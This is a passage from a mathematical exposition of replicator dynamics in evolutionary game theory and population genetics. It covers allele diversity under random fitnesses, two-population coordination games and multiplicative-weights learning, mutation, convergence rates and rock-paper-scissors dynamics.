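NP-hardness is a statement about worst-case matrices. Mehta and colleagues study more ordinary ones by drawing all the fitnesses independently from the same continuous distribution, subject only to $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$. They prove that, with probability at least $1/3 - o(1)$, every state in $\mathcal L$ is mixed, so almost every starting population retains at least two alleles. The $o(1)$ term vanishes as $n$ grows.

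The proof looks at the corners. If the diagonal entry $a_{ii}$ is not the largest in its row, some absent allele has a factor above 1 at corner $i$, and almost no population converges there. Diversity is therefore certain if no diagonal entry is the largest in its row. For one row, the diagonal entry is the largest with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of such rows is exactly 1. For two given rows the probability that both have this property is about $1/n^2$, and for three it is about $1/n^3$. By inclusion and exclusion, the probability that at least one row has it is at most about

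$$n\cdot\frac1n - \frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2} + \frac{n^3}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{n^3} = 1 - \frac12 + \frac16 = \frac23 ,$$

which leaves at least $1/3$ for the opposite event. If the alternating sum is continued, the probability that no diagonal entry is the largest in its row approaches $1/e \approx 0.37$. For two alleles it is exactly $1/3$, the chance that the mixed genotype is the fittest of the three.

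This figure is not the probability that a random population stays diverse. In the three-strategy example, one row, the third, has its largest entry on the diagonal, so diversity is not certain, but many starting populations still converge to a mixture.

The bound depends strongly on the assumption of independence. If each allele instead contributed a fixed amount to fitness, so that $a_{ij} = b_i + b_j$, the allele with the largest $b_i$ would always have the highest payoff and replace all the others. Real fitnesses need not follow either pattern, since genotypes that share an allele often resemble each other. A probability of one third therefore applies to the random model and is not an estimate for natural populations.

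Diversity also counts as surviving if only two alleles remain, and under random fitnesses most alleles disappear. Pittel (2017), in *On random quadratic forms*, describes how John Kingman bounded the number that remain, using the condition $a_{ij} \geq (a_{ii} + a_{jj})/2$, which every pair of alleles present at a local maximum must satisfy. Kingman showed that with fitnesses drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a large number $n$ of alleles, a local maximum very probably has at most $2.49\sqrt n$ of them. Pittel reduces the constant to 2.14 and extends the bound to a wider class of distributions. With 10,000 alleles, very probably no more than 214 can coexist at a local maximum.

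The true number may be much smaller. Pittel conjectures that the largest supports of local maxima grow only like a power of $\log n$. Pittel also finds that for every size from 2 up to $2n^{1/3}$ there are very probably many sets of alleles that pass Kingman's pairwise condition, but a set can pass without being the support of a local maximum. The global maximum of mean fitness typically has even fewer alleles. Chen and Pittel's *On sparsity of the solution to a random quadratic optimization problem* (2018) shows that, for uniform and some other fitness distributions, the probability that it has more than $k$ alleles falls exponentially with $k$, however many alleles there were at the start.

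## Analysing two populations that share a payoff

A single population can settle at a mixture, as in the sickle-cell example, because both sides of every encounter come from the same gene pool. If two separate populations meet each other and share a payoff, then for typical payoffs almost every starting point leads to a state with only one strategy in each population. Most of the proof follows from the one-population theorems, because the two populations can be combined into one.

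### The two-population map

Let $x$ be the state of one population and $y$ the state of the other. When strategy $i$ from the first population meets strategy $j$ from the second, both parties earn $b_{ij}$. The payoff matrix $B$ with these entries need not be symmetric or even square, but we assume that its entries are positive. The mean fitness is

$$m(x, y) = \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}x_iy_j ,$$

and each population follows its own replicator rule:

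$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{(By)_i}{m(x,y)}, \qquad y_j' = y_j\,\frac{(B^{\mathsf T}x)_j}{m(x,y)} .$$

Here $(By)_i = \sum_j b_{ij}y_j$ is the payoff to strategy $i$ against the other population, and $(B^{\mathsf T}x)_j = \sum_i b_{ij}x_i$ is the payoff to strategy $j$. A strategy's payoff does not depend on the shares in its own population, which strongly affects stability. At a fixed point, every strategy in use in either population earns $m$.

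In the genetic reading, a haploid organism has two genes. The share of allele $i$ of the first gene is $x_i$, the share of allele $j$ of the second is $y_j$, and the fitness of an individual that carries both is $b_{ij}$. Suppose the two genes are in *linkage equilibrium*, meaning that an individual's allele of one gene gives no information about its allele of the other. The combination $ij$ then has share $x_iy_j$ before selection and $x_iy_jb_{ij}/m$ afterwards. Summing the shares after selection over $j$ gives the formula for $x_i'$.

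This calculation assumes that the alleles of the two genes are combined independently, but selection destroys that independence. Suppose $B$ is the two-allele matrix from the sickle-cell example, used purely for its numbers, and all alleles start equally common. After selection, the combination of each gene's first allele has a share of 29.0 per cent. Each of these alleles now has a share of 61.3 per cent, so independence would require 37.6 per cent. Recombination closes only half of this gap in one generation, even for unlinked genes, which recombine in half of all offspring. The map is therefore exact for the first step from linkage equilibrium but in general only approximate after that.

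*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) assumes weak selection, meaning that all fitnesses lie between $1 - s$ and $1 + s$ for a small $s$. It relies on Nagylaki's theorem that the departure from independence between genes shrinks to order $s$ after about $3\log(1/s)$ generations, and that the population then stays close to a process with independent genes.

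### Genes as players of a learning algorithm

Computer scientists know the same map as a learning method. Under the *multiplicative-weights rule*, a player who chooses repeatedly among several options holds a probability for each one. After every round, the player multiplies each probability by a factor that increases with that option's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the linear version, the factor for an option with payoff $q_i$ is $1 + \eta q_i$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.

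Chastain and colleagues write each fitness as $b_{ij} = 1 + s\Delta_{ij}$, with $\Delta_{ij}$ between $-1$ and $1$. Since the $y_j$ sum to 1,

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{1 + s(\Delta y)_i}{1 + s\sum_{k}x_k(\Delta y)_k} ,$$

which is the linear rule with learning rate $s$ and payoffs $\Delta_{ij}$. In their interpretation the players are the genes, the strategies are the alleles, and a gene's mixed strategy is the list of its allele shares. Both players always earn the same, so this is a *coordination game*. The payoff to an allele is its average fitness across its current genetic partners, which they call its *mixability*.

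Dividing the factor by $\eta$ gives $1/\eta + q_i$, so the learning rate is the reciprocal of the background payoff $C$. *Making the most of potential* points out that an infinite learning rate gives exactly the replicator rule without background payoff.

Chastain and colleagues state as a theorem that evolution under weak selection "is precisely" this learning rule. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, object that the theorem holds exactly for only one step, because the next generation no longer satisfies the independence assumption. They add that Nagylaki's result needs selection to be weak relative to recombination, a condition Chastain and colleagues leave out.

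Meir and Parkes also give a version that is exact for all fitnesses and recombination rates, provided that selection comes before recombination. It replaces $(By)_i$ with the average fitness of the individuals that carry allele $i$. Allele shares alone then no longer determine the next generation, because this average depends on which alleles occur together. The analysis below covers the map with independent genes.

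### Stacking two populations into one

Nothing so far guarantees that the two populations converge. Chastain and colleagues derive convergence from a bound on *regret*, the amount by which a player's average payoff falls short of what the best fixed choice would have earned. But Meir and Parkes note that a player's strategy need not converge even when regret is small, and *Game changing mutation* criticises Chastain and colleagues for proving neither convergence nor a constant rise in fitness.

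In *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, Mehta and colleagues fill both gaps by a reduction to one population. Halve all the shares and write them in a single list, $z = (x/2,\ y/2)$, whose entries sum to 1. Choose a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ smaller than every entry of $B$, and build the larger matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \varepsilon & B - \varepsilon \\ B^{\mathsf T} - \varepsilon & \varepsilon \end{pmatrix},$$

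where each $\varepsilon$ on the diagonal stands for a whole block of entries equal to $\varepsilon$, and $B - \varepsilon$ means that $\varepsilon$ is subtracted from every entry. This matrix is positive, and it is symmetric even if $B$ is not.

For a strategy $i$ of the first population, the payoff in the stacked population is

$$(Az)_i = \varepsilon\sum_k \frac{x_k}{2} + \sum_j (b_{ij} - \varepsilon)\frac{y_j}{2} = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{(By)_i}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \frac{(By)_i}{2} .$$

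The same calculation gives $(B^{\mathsf T}x)_j/2$ for a strategy of the second population, so the stacked mean fitness is $m(x,y)/2$. The one-population map therefore takes $x_i/2$ to

$$\frac{x_i}{2}\cdot\frac{(By)_i/2}{m(x,y)/2} = \frac{x_i'}{2} ,$$

and likewise for $y$. Applying the one-population map to the stack gives the same result as updating the two populations separately and then stacking them.

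So mean fitness never falls, and by the Losert–Akin theorem each pair of populations converges to a single fixed point $(p, q)$. The argument uses weak selection only to make the entries of $B$ positive. The constant $\varepsilon$ cancels from the payoffs, and convergence would follow even with $\varepsilon = 0$, but a positive matrix also guarantees that the map has a smooth inverse.

### Why mixtures are unstable

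A pair of states is *pure* if each population uses only one strategy. The pure pair $(i, j)$ is a Nash equilibrium if $b_{ij}$ is the largest entry in its row and in its column, so neither population can gain by switching.

**Theorem.** If all entries of $B$ are positive and no row or column contains a repeated entry, then the set of starting pairs that do not converge to a pure Nash equilibrium has volume zero.

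To see why, take two strategies in each population and a fixed point $(p, q)$ at which all four are present. Let the share of strategy 1 deviate by a small amount $a$ in the first population and by $c$ in the second. To first order, mean fitness does not change, and the deviations in the next generation are

$$a' = a + \frac{p_1p_2D}{m}\,c, \qquad c' = c + \frac{q_1q_2D}{m}\,a, \qquad D = b_{11} - b_{12} - b_{21} + b_{22} .$$

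A deviation in one population changes payoffs only in the other, so nothing makes it shrink by itself. The two eigenvalues are $1 + k$ and $1 - k$ with

$$k = \frac{|D|\sqrt{p_1p_2q_1q_2}}{m} .$$

If $k$ is positive, one eigenvalue exceeds 1 and the fixed point is unstable. $k$ can fail to be positive only if $D = 0$. In that case, the payoff difference between the first population's two strategies is the same against either opponent, so their payoffs can be equal, as the fixed point requires, only if that difference is zero. Two entries in a column would then be equal, which the theorem excludes. The theorem also excludes fixed points at which only one population is mixed, because these also require two equal entries.

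The eigenvalues pair up for any number of strategies. If deviations $u$ and $v$ in the two populations grow together by the factor $1 + k$, then $u$ and $-v$ change together by the factor $1 - k$. Mehta and colleagues reach this conclusion with a longer argument that uses the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

Novak and Barton, in *When does frequency-independent selection maintain genetic variation?*, give a shorter argument for any number of genes in linkage equilibrium. An allele's fitness does not depend on the shares of its own gene's alleles, and they use this to calculate that the eigenvalues within the support average exactly 1. Unless all of them equal 1, a case they set aside as degenerate, at least one is larger than 1 in absolute value.

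It remains to show that almost no starting pair leads to an unstable point. The one-population theorem cannot simply be quoted here, because the stacks in which each half sums to $1/2$ have zero volume among all states of the larger population. Mehta and colleagues therefore repeat the argument for pairs $(x, y)$, using the smooth inverse and pointwise convergence as before. The condition on rows and columns still allows a continuum of mixed equilibria, as in their example

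$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 4 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

When the second population is at $(1/2,\ 1/2)$, all three strategies of the first population earn 2.5. Every state of the first population on the segment from $(1/2,\ 1/2,\ 0)$ to $(0,\ 1/4,\ 3/4)$ then forms a Nash equilibrium with that state of the second. Nevertheless, the dynamics converge to one of the two pure pairs with payoff 4 from almost every starting point.

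### The same matrix with one population and with two

The two-allele matrix shows how much depends on the number of populations. With

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

both models have a fixed point at which strategy 1 has the share $8/9$, in the single population or in each of the two. There $m = 41/45$ and $D = -0.9$, which gives $k = 4/41$.

In a single population, the two deviations are equal, so $c = a$ and the only eigenvalue is $1 - 4/41 = 37/41 \approx 0.902$, the factor already found for the attracting mixture. Two populations can also deviate in opposite directions. When $c = -a$, the eigenvalue is $1 + 4/41 = 45/41 \approx 1.098$, so a small difference between the populations grows by almost 10 per cent per generation.

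Suppose that strategy 1 starts at a share of 0.6 in one population and 0.4 in the other. Both shares rise at first, as they would in a single population, reaching 0.913 and 0.542 after four generations. The larger share then keeps rising while the smaller one falls, and after ten generations they are 0.993 and 0.441. The smaller share drops below 1 per cent after a little more than 50 generations. The populations converge to the pure pair in which the first uses only strategy 1 and the second only strategy 2. Mean fitness rises from 0.784 to 1, compared with 0.911 at the mixture.

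If both populations start with the same mixed state, they stay identical and converge to the mixture. These starting points form the diagonal of the square of all pairs, and the diagonal has zero area. For this matrix, the two-population theorem excludes exactly the diagonal, and the one-population model covers only the diagonal, so the two results do not conflict.

In biological terms, the best genotype contains one allele of each kind. Novak and Barton explain that a diploid population under random mating cannot consist only of such individuals, unless having two copies of either allele is lethal, because mating keeps producing individuals with two copies of the same allele. In a haploid organism with two separate genes, however, one gene can become fixed for its allele 1 and the other for its allele 2, so that every individual has the best combination.

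The two populations can converge to a pure pair that is not the best one. Mehta and colleagues calculate the share of starting pairs that leads to each outcome when matching strategies give a payoff of 1 or $w > 1$ and mismatched ones give 0. For $w = 3$, their formula implies that about 82 per cent of starting pairs lead to the better outcome. Averaged over random starts, final mean fitness is at least 86 per cent of the maximum for every $w$, and this percentage is lowest near $w = 2.02$.

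Larger matrices have more local peaks. Meir and Parkes simulated the full two-gene model, including departures from independence, with eight alleles of one gene and five of the other. Most of the 1,000 random cases in each experiment ended below the highest possible fitness.

### The dispute over diversity

Chastain and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion from the same game. To find out whether selection under sexual reproduction leaves several alleles of each gene, they counted mixed fixed points. Let the fitnesses be independent random numbers with distributions symmetric around 1, and choose $d$ alleles of each gene. A fixed point that uses exactly these alleles and has mean fitness above 1 exists if and only if the matrix of deviations from 1 has an inverse whose row sums and column sums are all positive.

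They bound this probability from below by reversing the signs of whole rows and columns. These reversals do not change the probability distribution, and there are $2^{2d-1}$ different ones. Starting from any matrix, each reversal of a row or column with a negative sum raises the total of all entries, so repeating this must eventually produce a matrix with no negative row or column sums. Applying this to the inverse shows that at least one of the $2^{2d-1}$ versions qualifies, so the probability is at least $1/2^{2d-1}$.

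With 20 alleles of each gene, there are $15{,}504^2$ ways to choose five of each, so the expected number of mixed fixed points of this size is more than 469,000, compared with only 400 pure pairs. Chastain and colleagues concluded that "genetic diversity does not suffer much at equilibrium".

*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) presented the connection to a wider scientific audience. According to Meir and Parkes, the paper also claimed that each gene in effect maximises its cumulative fitness plus the *entropy* of its allele shares, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) reported a comparison with investors who keep a diversified portfolio.

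Nicholas Barton, Sebastian Novak and Tiago Paixão replied in a commentary in the same journal. Their institute's account of the commentary, IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014), describes the link with the learning algorithm as a surprising parallel between two fields. The disagreement was about diversity. According to the commentary, as quoted by Mehta and colleagues, biologists widely believe that selection on haploids cannot keep several alleles at a stable equilibrium, although there seemed to be no formal proof.

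The theorem on pure equilibria provides a proof for two genes in linkage equilibrium under constant selection. Random fitnesses are distinct with probability 1, so all the mixed fixed points that Chastain and colleagues counted are unstable. Their count is correct, but it does not show where populations end up. Mehta and colleagues still accept mixability as a description of each step. But two alleles can both persist only if their average mixabilities over time are nearly equal, which is rare.

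The entropy claim is no better as an argument for diversity. Entropy is zero once a single allele remains. It also cannot exceed $\ln n$ for a gene with $n$ alleles, whereas the cumulative advantage of a fitter allele can grow without limit and eventually outweigh the entropy.

Meir and Parkes add that the underlying regret bound is only a weak guarantee of fitness. The average fitness over $T$ generations is at most $s^2 + \ln(n)/T$ below what any fixed allele would have achieved. For $s = 0.01$, ten alleles and 10,000 generations, this bound is about 0.0003. But regret is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so the bound holds even for a population that settles at the worst local peak.

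The question is less settled for genes that are not in linkage equilibrium. Meir and Parkes cite constructed examples in which the full genotype model never converges. Novak and Barton examined the case in which selection and recombination are both weak and equal in strength. They drew random genotype frequencies for two to six genes and tested the stability of the corresponding equilibria. All of the more than 100,000 equilibria were unstable, though for two genes the instability was sometimes so slight that variation would disappear extremely slowly.

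Pontz and Feldman (2020), in *Loss of genetic variation in the two-locus multiallelic haploid model*, write that there are still few proofs of the general belief. They give a condition on two-gene fitnesses under which one genotype takes over from every starting point.

Selection that changes over time can maintain diversity even in haploids. Novak and Barton constructed a two-gene example in which the interaction between the genes changes sign with alternating seasons. All alleles persist, but only if the genes are partially linked. They doubt that this mechanism explains much of the variation in nature, because a slight overall advantage of one allele is enough to disrupt it.

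### Adding mutation

Mehta and colleagues conclude that lasting diversity in haploids must come from processes other than selection, such as mutation. In *Mutation, Sexual Reproduction and Survival in Dynamic Environments*, Mehta and colleagues add mutation to the map. With $n$ alleles per gene and a probability $\tau \leq 1/n$ for each possible mutation, the new share of allele $i$ is

$$x_i' = (1 - n\tau)\,x_i\,\frac{(By)_i}{m} + \tau ,$$

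with the corresponding formula for $y_j'$. No share can now fall below $\tau$ after the first generation.

The product that replaces mean fitness in their convergence proof is

$$P(x, y) = m(x,y)^{1 - n\tau}\,\prod_i x_i^{\tau}\,\prod_j y_j^{\tau} .$$

Differentiating it shows how the map arises from Baum and Eagon's inequality:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = P\left((1 - n\tau)\,x_i\,\frac{(By)_i}{m} + \tau\right).$$

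The bracketed expressions, summed over $i$, equal 1, so dividing by the total gives the mutation map. If $\tau$ is rational, some whole-number power of $P$ is a polynomial to which the inequality applies, so $P$ never decreases. Mehta and colleagues state the result for every $\tau$ up to $1/n$. At $\tau = 0$, $P$ is ordinary mean fitness.

For the two-allele matrix with $\tau = 0.01$, the pure pair is no longer a fixed point. A nearby fixed point is attracting, and the rarer allele there has a share of 1.4 per cent in one gene and 10.1 per cent in the other. The share is larger in the second gene because its rarer allele reduces fitness by only about a tenth. As two populations move from the pure pair to this fixed point, their mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.980, while the product of their allele shares rises from zero.

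This loss can be beneficial when conditions change. Mehta and colleagues also consider an environment that switches at random among several states, each with its own matrix $B$. The population's size is multiplied by its mean fitness every generation. They add small random disturbances and treat an allele as extinct when its share falls below a threshold. No single genotype can sustain itself in the long run across all the states.

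Without mutation, the population eventually stays in one environment long enough to lose all but one genotype, and it then dies out with probability 1. With mutation, it has a positive chance of surviving forever if the environment changes rarely enough and always favours most of the alleles. Whenever the environment changes, some individuals already carry alleles suited to the new conditions.

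## Estimating how fast shares converge

For symmetric payoffs, every population converges to a single state, but the theorem does not estimate how many generations this takes. The earlier bound on the payoff variances does not either, because a population can stay near a fixed point for a long time before leaving it. Estimating the total time requires both the time a population takes to get close to its limit and the rate at which it converges from there, which is easier to find.

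### Geometric convergence

Suppose all the growth factors (the eigenvalues) at the limit are below 1, and let $\lambda$ be the largest. The map is almost linear near the limit, so the distance to the limit typically shrinks by a factor close to $\lambda$ each generation and halves in about $\ln 2/\ln(1/\lambda)$ generations.

In the sickle-cell example, $\lambda = 37/41 \approx 0.902$. The distance to the mixture $(8/9,\ 1/9)$ therefore halves in roughly 6.75 generations, and each further correct decimal place takes about 22 generations. In the three-strategy example, the distance halves in about 2.1 generations near $(1/3,\ 2/3,\ 0)$ and in 1.7 near the corner with only strategy 3.

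These figures apply only close to the limit. If $q$ is the share of the sickle allele, the exact factor for one generation is

$$\frac{q' - 1/9}{q - 1/9} = 1 - \frac{0.9\,q(1-q)}{m(q)} .$$

The fraction of the gap to equilibrium that remains after one generation is 0.710 at $q = 0.5$ and rises to 0.902 as $q$ falls to $1/9$. At $q = 0.01$ it is 0.990, so a population in which the sickle allele is this rare closes only 1 per cent of the gap in a generation.

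For a generic positive symmetric matrix, almost every population converges to a state where all factors are below 1, so convergence is normally geometric. Convergence can be even faster when the factors are zero. Mehta and colleagues consider payoffs that are zero off the diagonal, so that each strategy earns only from its own kind. The ratio of two strategies' payoffs is then squared every generation. A strategy that initially earns 10 per cent more than its rival earns $1.1^{1024} \approx 10^{42}$ times as much after ten generations.

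### The recessive lethal gene

Convergence can be much slower when a factor is exactly 1. The standard example is an allele that kills every individual with two copies and has no effect in single copy:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Let $q < 1$ be the share of the lethal allele. Its fitness is $1 - q$ and the mean fitness is $1 - q^2$, so

$$q' = \frac{q(1-q)}{1-q^2} = \frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac1{q'} = \frac1q + 1 .$$

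The reciprocal of the share rises by 1 every generation, which gives

$$q_t = \frac{q_0}{1 + t\,q_0} .$$

A share that starts at 0.5 takes 8 generations to fall to 0.1, 98 to reach 0.01 and 998 to reach 0.001. Halving a share of $q$ takes $1/q$ generations, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

This is because selection acts only against eggs with two copies of the allele. At $q = 0.01$, one fertilised egg in 10,000 has two copies, while 198 have one copy and survive as well as those with none. *Loss of function mutations in essential genes cause embryonic lethality in pigs* describes the same effect in simulations of 1,000 replicate populations over 25 generations, where the decline was slower at low frequencies because two carriers rarely mated. Because these populations were finite, chance could also raise or lower the allele's share, but the deaths of double carriers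 seemed to stop it rising above about 10 per cent. In an infinite population, the formula predicts a fall from 0.1 to 0.029 over 25 generations, but only from 0.01 to 0.008.

The lethal allele declines much faster if a single copy is even slightly harmful. If carriers of one copy have fitness 0.98 instead of 1, the factor at the corner without the lethal allele is 0.98, and the share falls from 0.5 to 0.001 in 151 generations instead of 998. Predicting a very slow decline therefore requires knowing that the factor is exactly 1, not just close to it.

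### Rates from the Łojasiewicz exponent

The Łojasiewicz inequality covers both cases. As before, $\delta_t$ is the shortfall of mean fitness from its limit and $|g|$ the length of the gradient on the sphere. Combining the inequality $|g| \geq c\,\delta_t^{\theta}$ with the lower bound on the gain in one generation gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \leq \delta_t - \kappa\,\delta_t^{2\theta}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{3c^2}{64M} .$$

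If $\theta = 1/2$, each generation removes at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the shortfall $\delta_t$. The remaining path has length at most a constant times $\sqrt{\delta_t}$, so the distance to the limit also decreases geometrically. If $\theta > 1/2$, the guaranteed fraction is $\kappa\,\delta_t^{2\theta-1}$, which goes to zero as the population approaches its limit. The shortfall is then at most of order $t^{-1/(2\theta-1)}$, and the distance on the sphere is at most of order $t^{-(1-\theta)/(2\theta-1)}$.

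This division is standard in optimisation, where geometric convergence is called "linear". *Convergence rates for an inertial algorithm of gradient type* (2018) obtains linear rates for positive exponents up to $1/2$ and slower rates for larger exponents. *Exponential convergence of Sobolev gradient descent for a class of nonlinear eigenproblems* (2019) has a general theorem of the same kind for descent sequences, but uses the opposite convention for the exponent.

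For the recessive lethal, the shortfall is $q^2$ and the payoff variance is $q^3(1-q)$. Since $|g| = 4\sqrt V$, the size of the gradient is close to $4q^{3/2} = 4\delta^{3/4}$, so $\theta = 3/4$. The general bounds are then of order $1/t^2$ for the shortfall and $1/\sqrt t$ for the distance on the sphere. Squaring the distance bound gives $1/t$ for the allele's share, which agrees with the exact formula.

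If no factor equals 1, the second derivatives on the sphere form an invertible matrix and $\theta = 1/2$. Convergence can still be fast when a factor equals 1. In the earlier example with two duplicate strategies, the fixed points form a line, and the factor of 1 belongs to movement along it. The population only has to approach the line, and the factor for that is $2/3$.

### Deadlines that can be computed in advance

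To bound the number of generations convergence takes, we need a region where a minimum rate is guaranteed. In the three-strategy example, one such region is $x_3 \geq 0.8$, near the corner where everyone uses strategy 3. There, strategy 1 earns at most $11/13$ as much as strategy 3, and strategy 2 at most half as much. By the ratio rule, $(x_1 + x_2)/x_3$ is multiplied by at most $11/13$ each generation. The share of strategy 3 therefore rises, and the population stays in the region. The ratio starts at no more than 0.25, so it falls below 0.001 within 34 generations. It can fall faster than this bound requires. From $(0.2,\ 0,\ 0.8)$, it takes 14 generations.

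Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, proves bounds of this kind for two populations in continuous time, even if they do not share a payoff. The bounds apply to convergence to a *strict* pure equilibrium, where either population would lower its own payoff by changing strategy alone. If each population's equilibrium strategy is common enough at the start to guarantee it a payoff advantage, the combined share of all other strategies falls below $\varepsilon$ within about $\ln(C/\varepsilon)$ divided by that advantage, where the constant $C$ depends on the starting region.

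Hirota also gives a test that can guarantee convergence when one population lacks this advantage at first. In one example with four strategies, the target's share starts at 10 per cent in the first population and 96 per cent in the second. The second share initially falls, but both populations converge to the target. In random games, as the number of strategies grows, the test covers a rapidly shrinking fraction of the starting states that lead to the target. The discrete-time extension applies to exponential weights, a different update rule from the replicator map.

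### Delay near saddles

A deadline for one region cannot be extended to all starting states. The *stable set* of a saddle consists of the states that converge to it. Suppose that a population starts at a small distance $e$ from this set, and that the saddle has one factor $\lambda$ above 1. Once the population is near the saddle, its distance from the stable set grows like $e\lambda^t$. It reaches a fixed distance $r$ only after about

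$$t \approx \frac{\ln(r/e)}{\ln\lambda}$$

generations. This delay is proportional to $\ln(1/e)$ for small $e$, so it has no upper limit as $e$ goes to zero. No single number of generations is enough for every start, even for one fixed matrix.

At the centre of the three-strategy example, $\lambda \approx 1.289$, so starting ten times closer to the stable curve adds about nine generations to the delay. Long delays are rare for random starts because the chance of starting within $e$ of the curve is roughly proportional to $e$. The curve separates the two outcomes, so the populations whose outcome is hardest to predict are also slow to reach that outcome.

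Convergence that is fast elsewhere does not prevent the delay. When each strategy earns only from its own kind, an initial payoff ratio $c > 1$ becomes $c^{2^t}$ after $t$ generations. Reaching a ratio of $1/\varepsilon$ therefore takes

$$t = \log_2\ln\frac1\varepsilon + \log_2\frac1{\ln c}$$

generations, rounded up. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the first term is less than 4. The second is about 20 if the two payoffs initially differ by one part in a million, and about 40 if they differ by one part in a trillion. Mehta and colleagues give a bound of order $\log\log(1/(z\varepsilon))$, where $z$ is the initial payoff ratio. It omits the second term, so it is too low when the payoffs start almost equal.

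Populations often start near an unstable point because a new mutation has appeared. In the sickle-cell example, the sickle allele's share starts at one in a million, grows by a factor of about 1.11 per generation, and takes 66 generations to reach one in a thousand. Mean fitness rises only from 0.9000 to 0.9002 in that time, so a nearly constant mean is poor evidence that a population has settled.

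### Exponential lower bounds for learning rules

A single saddle causes a long delay only for unusual starts, but in a large game even an ordinary start can lead past a long series of unstable states. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove this for a family of learning algorithms in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*. In each round, a player adds up what every strategy would have earned so far, then chooses the mixture $x$ that maximises its total payoff minus $R(x)/\eta$. Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and the *regulariser* $R$ is a convex function that discourages extreme mixtures.

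With $R(x) = \sum_i x_i\ln x_i$ and a constant learning rate, this is the exponential form of multiplicative weights,

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,e^{\eta u_i}}{\sum_k x_k\,e^{\eta u_k}},$$

where $u_i$ is the current payoff to strategy $i$.

The lower bound is for two players who have $m$ strategies each and always receive the same payoff. This makes the game a *potential game*, in which any player's gain from switching equals the change in a single function shared by all players. Both players start with equal probabilities for all strategies. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a payoff matrix for which at least $2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$ rounds pass before the players reach even an approximate Nash equilibrium. Until then, one of the players could always gain at least $1/(8m)$ by switching. The $\Omega$ means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to $m\log m$. The theorem covers every regulariser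 that treats all strategies alike and learning rates $t^{-\alpha}$ with $0 \leq \alpha < 1$. For $m = 21$, their estimate exceeds $10^{14}$ rounds.

The matrix contains the payoffs $3, 4, \dots, 2m-1$ along a spiral, each in the same row or column as the one before. Almost all other entries are zero, but an extra row and column have large negative payoffs that send the players to the start of the spiral. They can then advance only one entry at a time. While they earn $k$, a strategy they will need later earns almost nothing and falls behind by about $k$ per round. When they need it, it catches up by only about 1 per round. The players therefore spend longer at each successive entry, and the total time grows like a factorial.

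Anagnostides and colleagues prove an upper bound for all algorithms with vanishing average regret. If the players take turns and move only when they gain at least $\varepsilon$, they come within $2\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium after at most $\exp(O(1/\varepsilon^2))$ rounds. For *fictitious play*, in which each player always uses the strategy with the highest total so far, the lower bound is doubly exponential in the number of players $n$. With two strategies each, it can take at least $(c\,2^n)!$ rounds for some constant $c > 0$.

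None of these theorems covers the replicator map, which multiplies shares by a linear factor $C + u_i$, where $C$ is the background payoff. Exponential weights depend on the sum of past payoffs, whereas the replicator map depends on the sum of the logarithms $\ln(C + u_i)$. These logarithms are not the payoffs of any matrix game, so relabeling them as payoffs does not extend the theorems to the replicator map.

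The mechanism behind it does seem to carry over. Suppose that a strategy earns 0 for one generation while its rival earns $k$, and later earns $k + 1$ against the rival's $k$. Under the replicator map, the number of later generations needed to make up for the lost one is

$$\frac{\ln\big((C+k)/C\big)}{\ln\big((C+k+1)/(C+k)\big)},$$

which is always more than $k$. For $C = k = 10$ it is about 14, compared with 10 under exponential weights. This makes an exponential lower bound for the replicator map plausible. The calculation leaves out the rounds in which players mix several strategies, however, and controlling those rounds is the hard part of the proof for exponential weights.

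## Checking whether the guarantees apply: non-symmetric payoffs and other update rules

Mean fitness rises and every population settles at one state if payoffs are symmetric and the population follows the linear update rule. Many models called replicator dynamics lack one of these conditions. Without symmetric payoffs, the population may still settle, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, even though mean fitness falls there. But with three strategies or two populations, shares can circle forever. A different update rule can produce chaos even with two strategies and symmetric payoffs.

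### Rock–paper–scissors

Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. List the strategies in the order rock, paper, scissors, and let a tie pay $a$, a loss $b$ and a win $c$, with $c > a > b \geq 0$. The payoff matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & c \\ c & a & b \\ b & c & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row sums to $a + b + c$, so the centre of the triangle is a fixed point, and it is the only one with all three strategies present. To find out whether populations approach it, Hofbauer uses the function

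$$L(x) = \frac{x_1x_2x_3}{m(x)},$$

which is zero on the edges and largest at the centre. If $a^2 < bc$, $L$ rises every generation, and every population with all three strategies converges to the centre. If $a^2 > bc$, $L$ falls, and every such population moves out to the edges unless it starts exactly at the centre. If $a^2 = bc$, $L$ is constant and populations circle the centre, as in the earlier example with payoffs 2, 1 and 4.

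The reason for the product $bc$ comes out in a short calculation. Write $w_i$ for the payoff $(Ax)_i$. The formula $m^2\,m(x') = \sum a_{ij}x_ix_jw_iw_j$ from the proof about mean fitness does not need symmetric payoffs, and it gives

$$\frac{L(x)}{L(x')} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}x_ix_jw_iw_j}{w_1w_2w_3} = 1 + (a^2 - bc)\,\frac{E}{w_1w_2w_3},$$

where the last step is plain expansion and

$$E = \sum_i x_i^3w_i - (a + b + c)\,x_1x_2x_3 .$$

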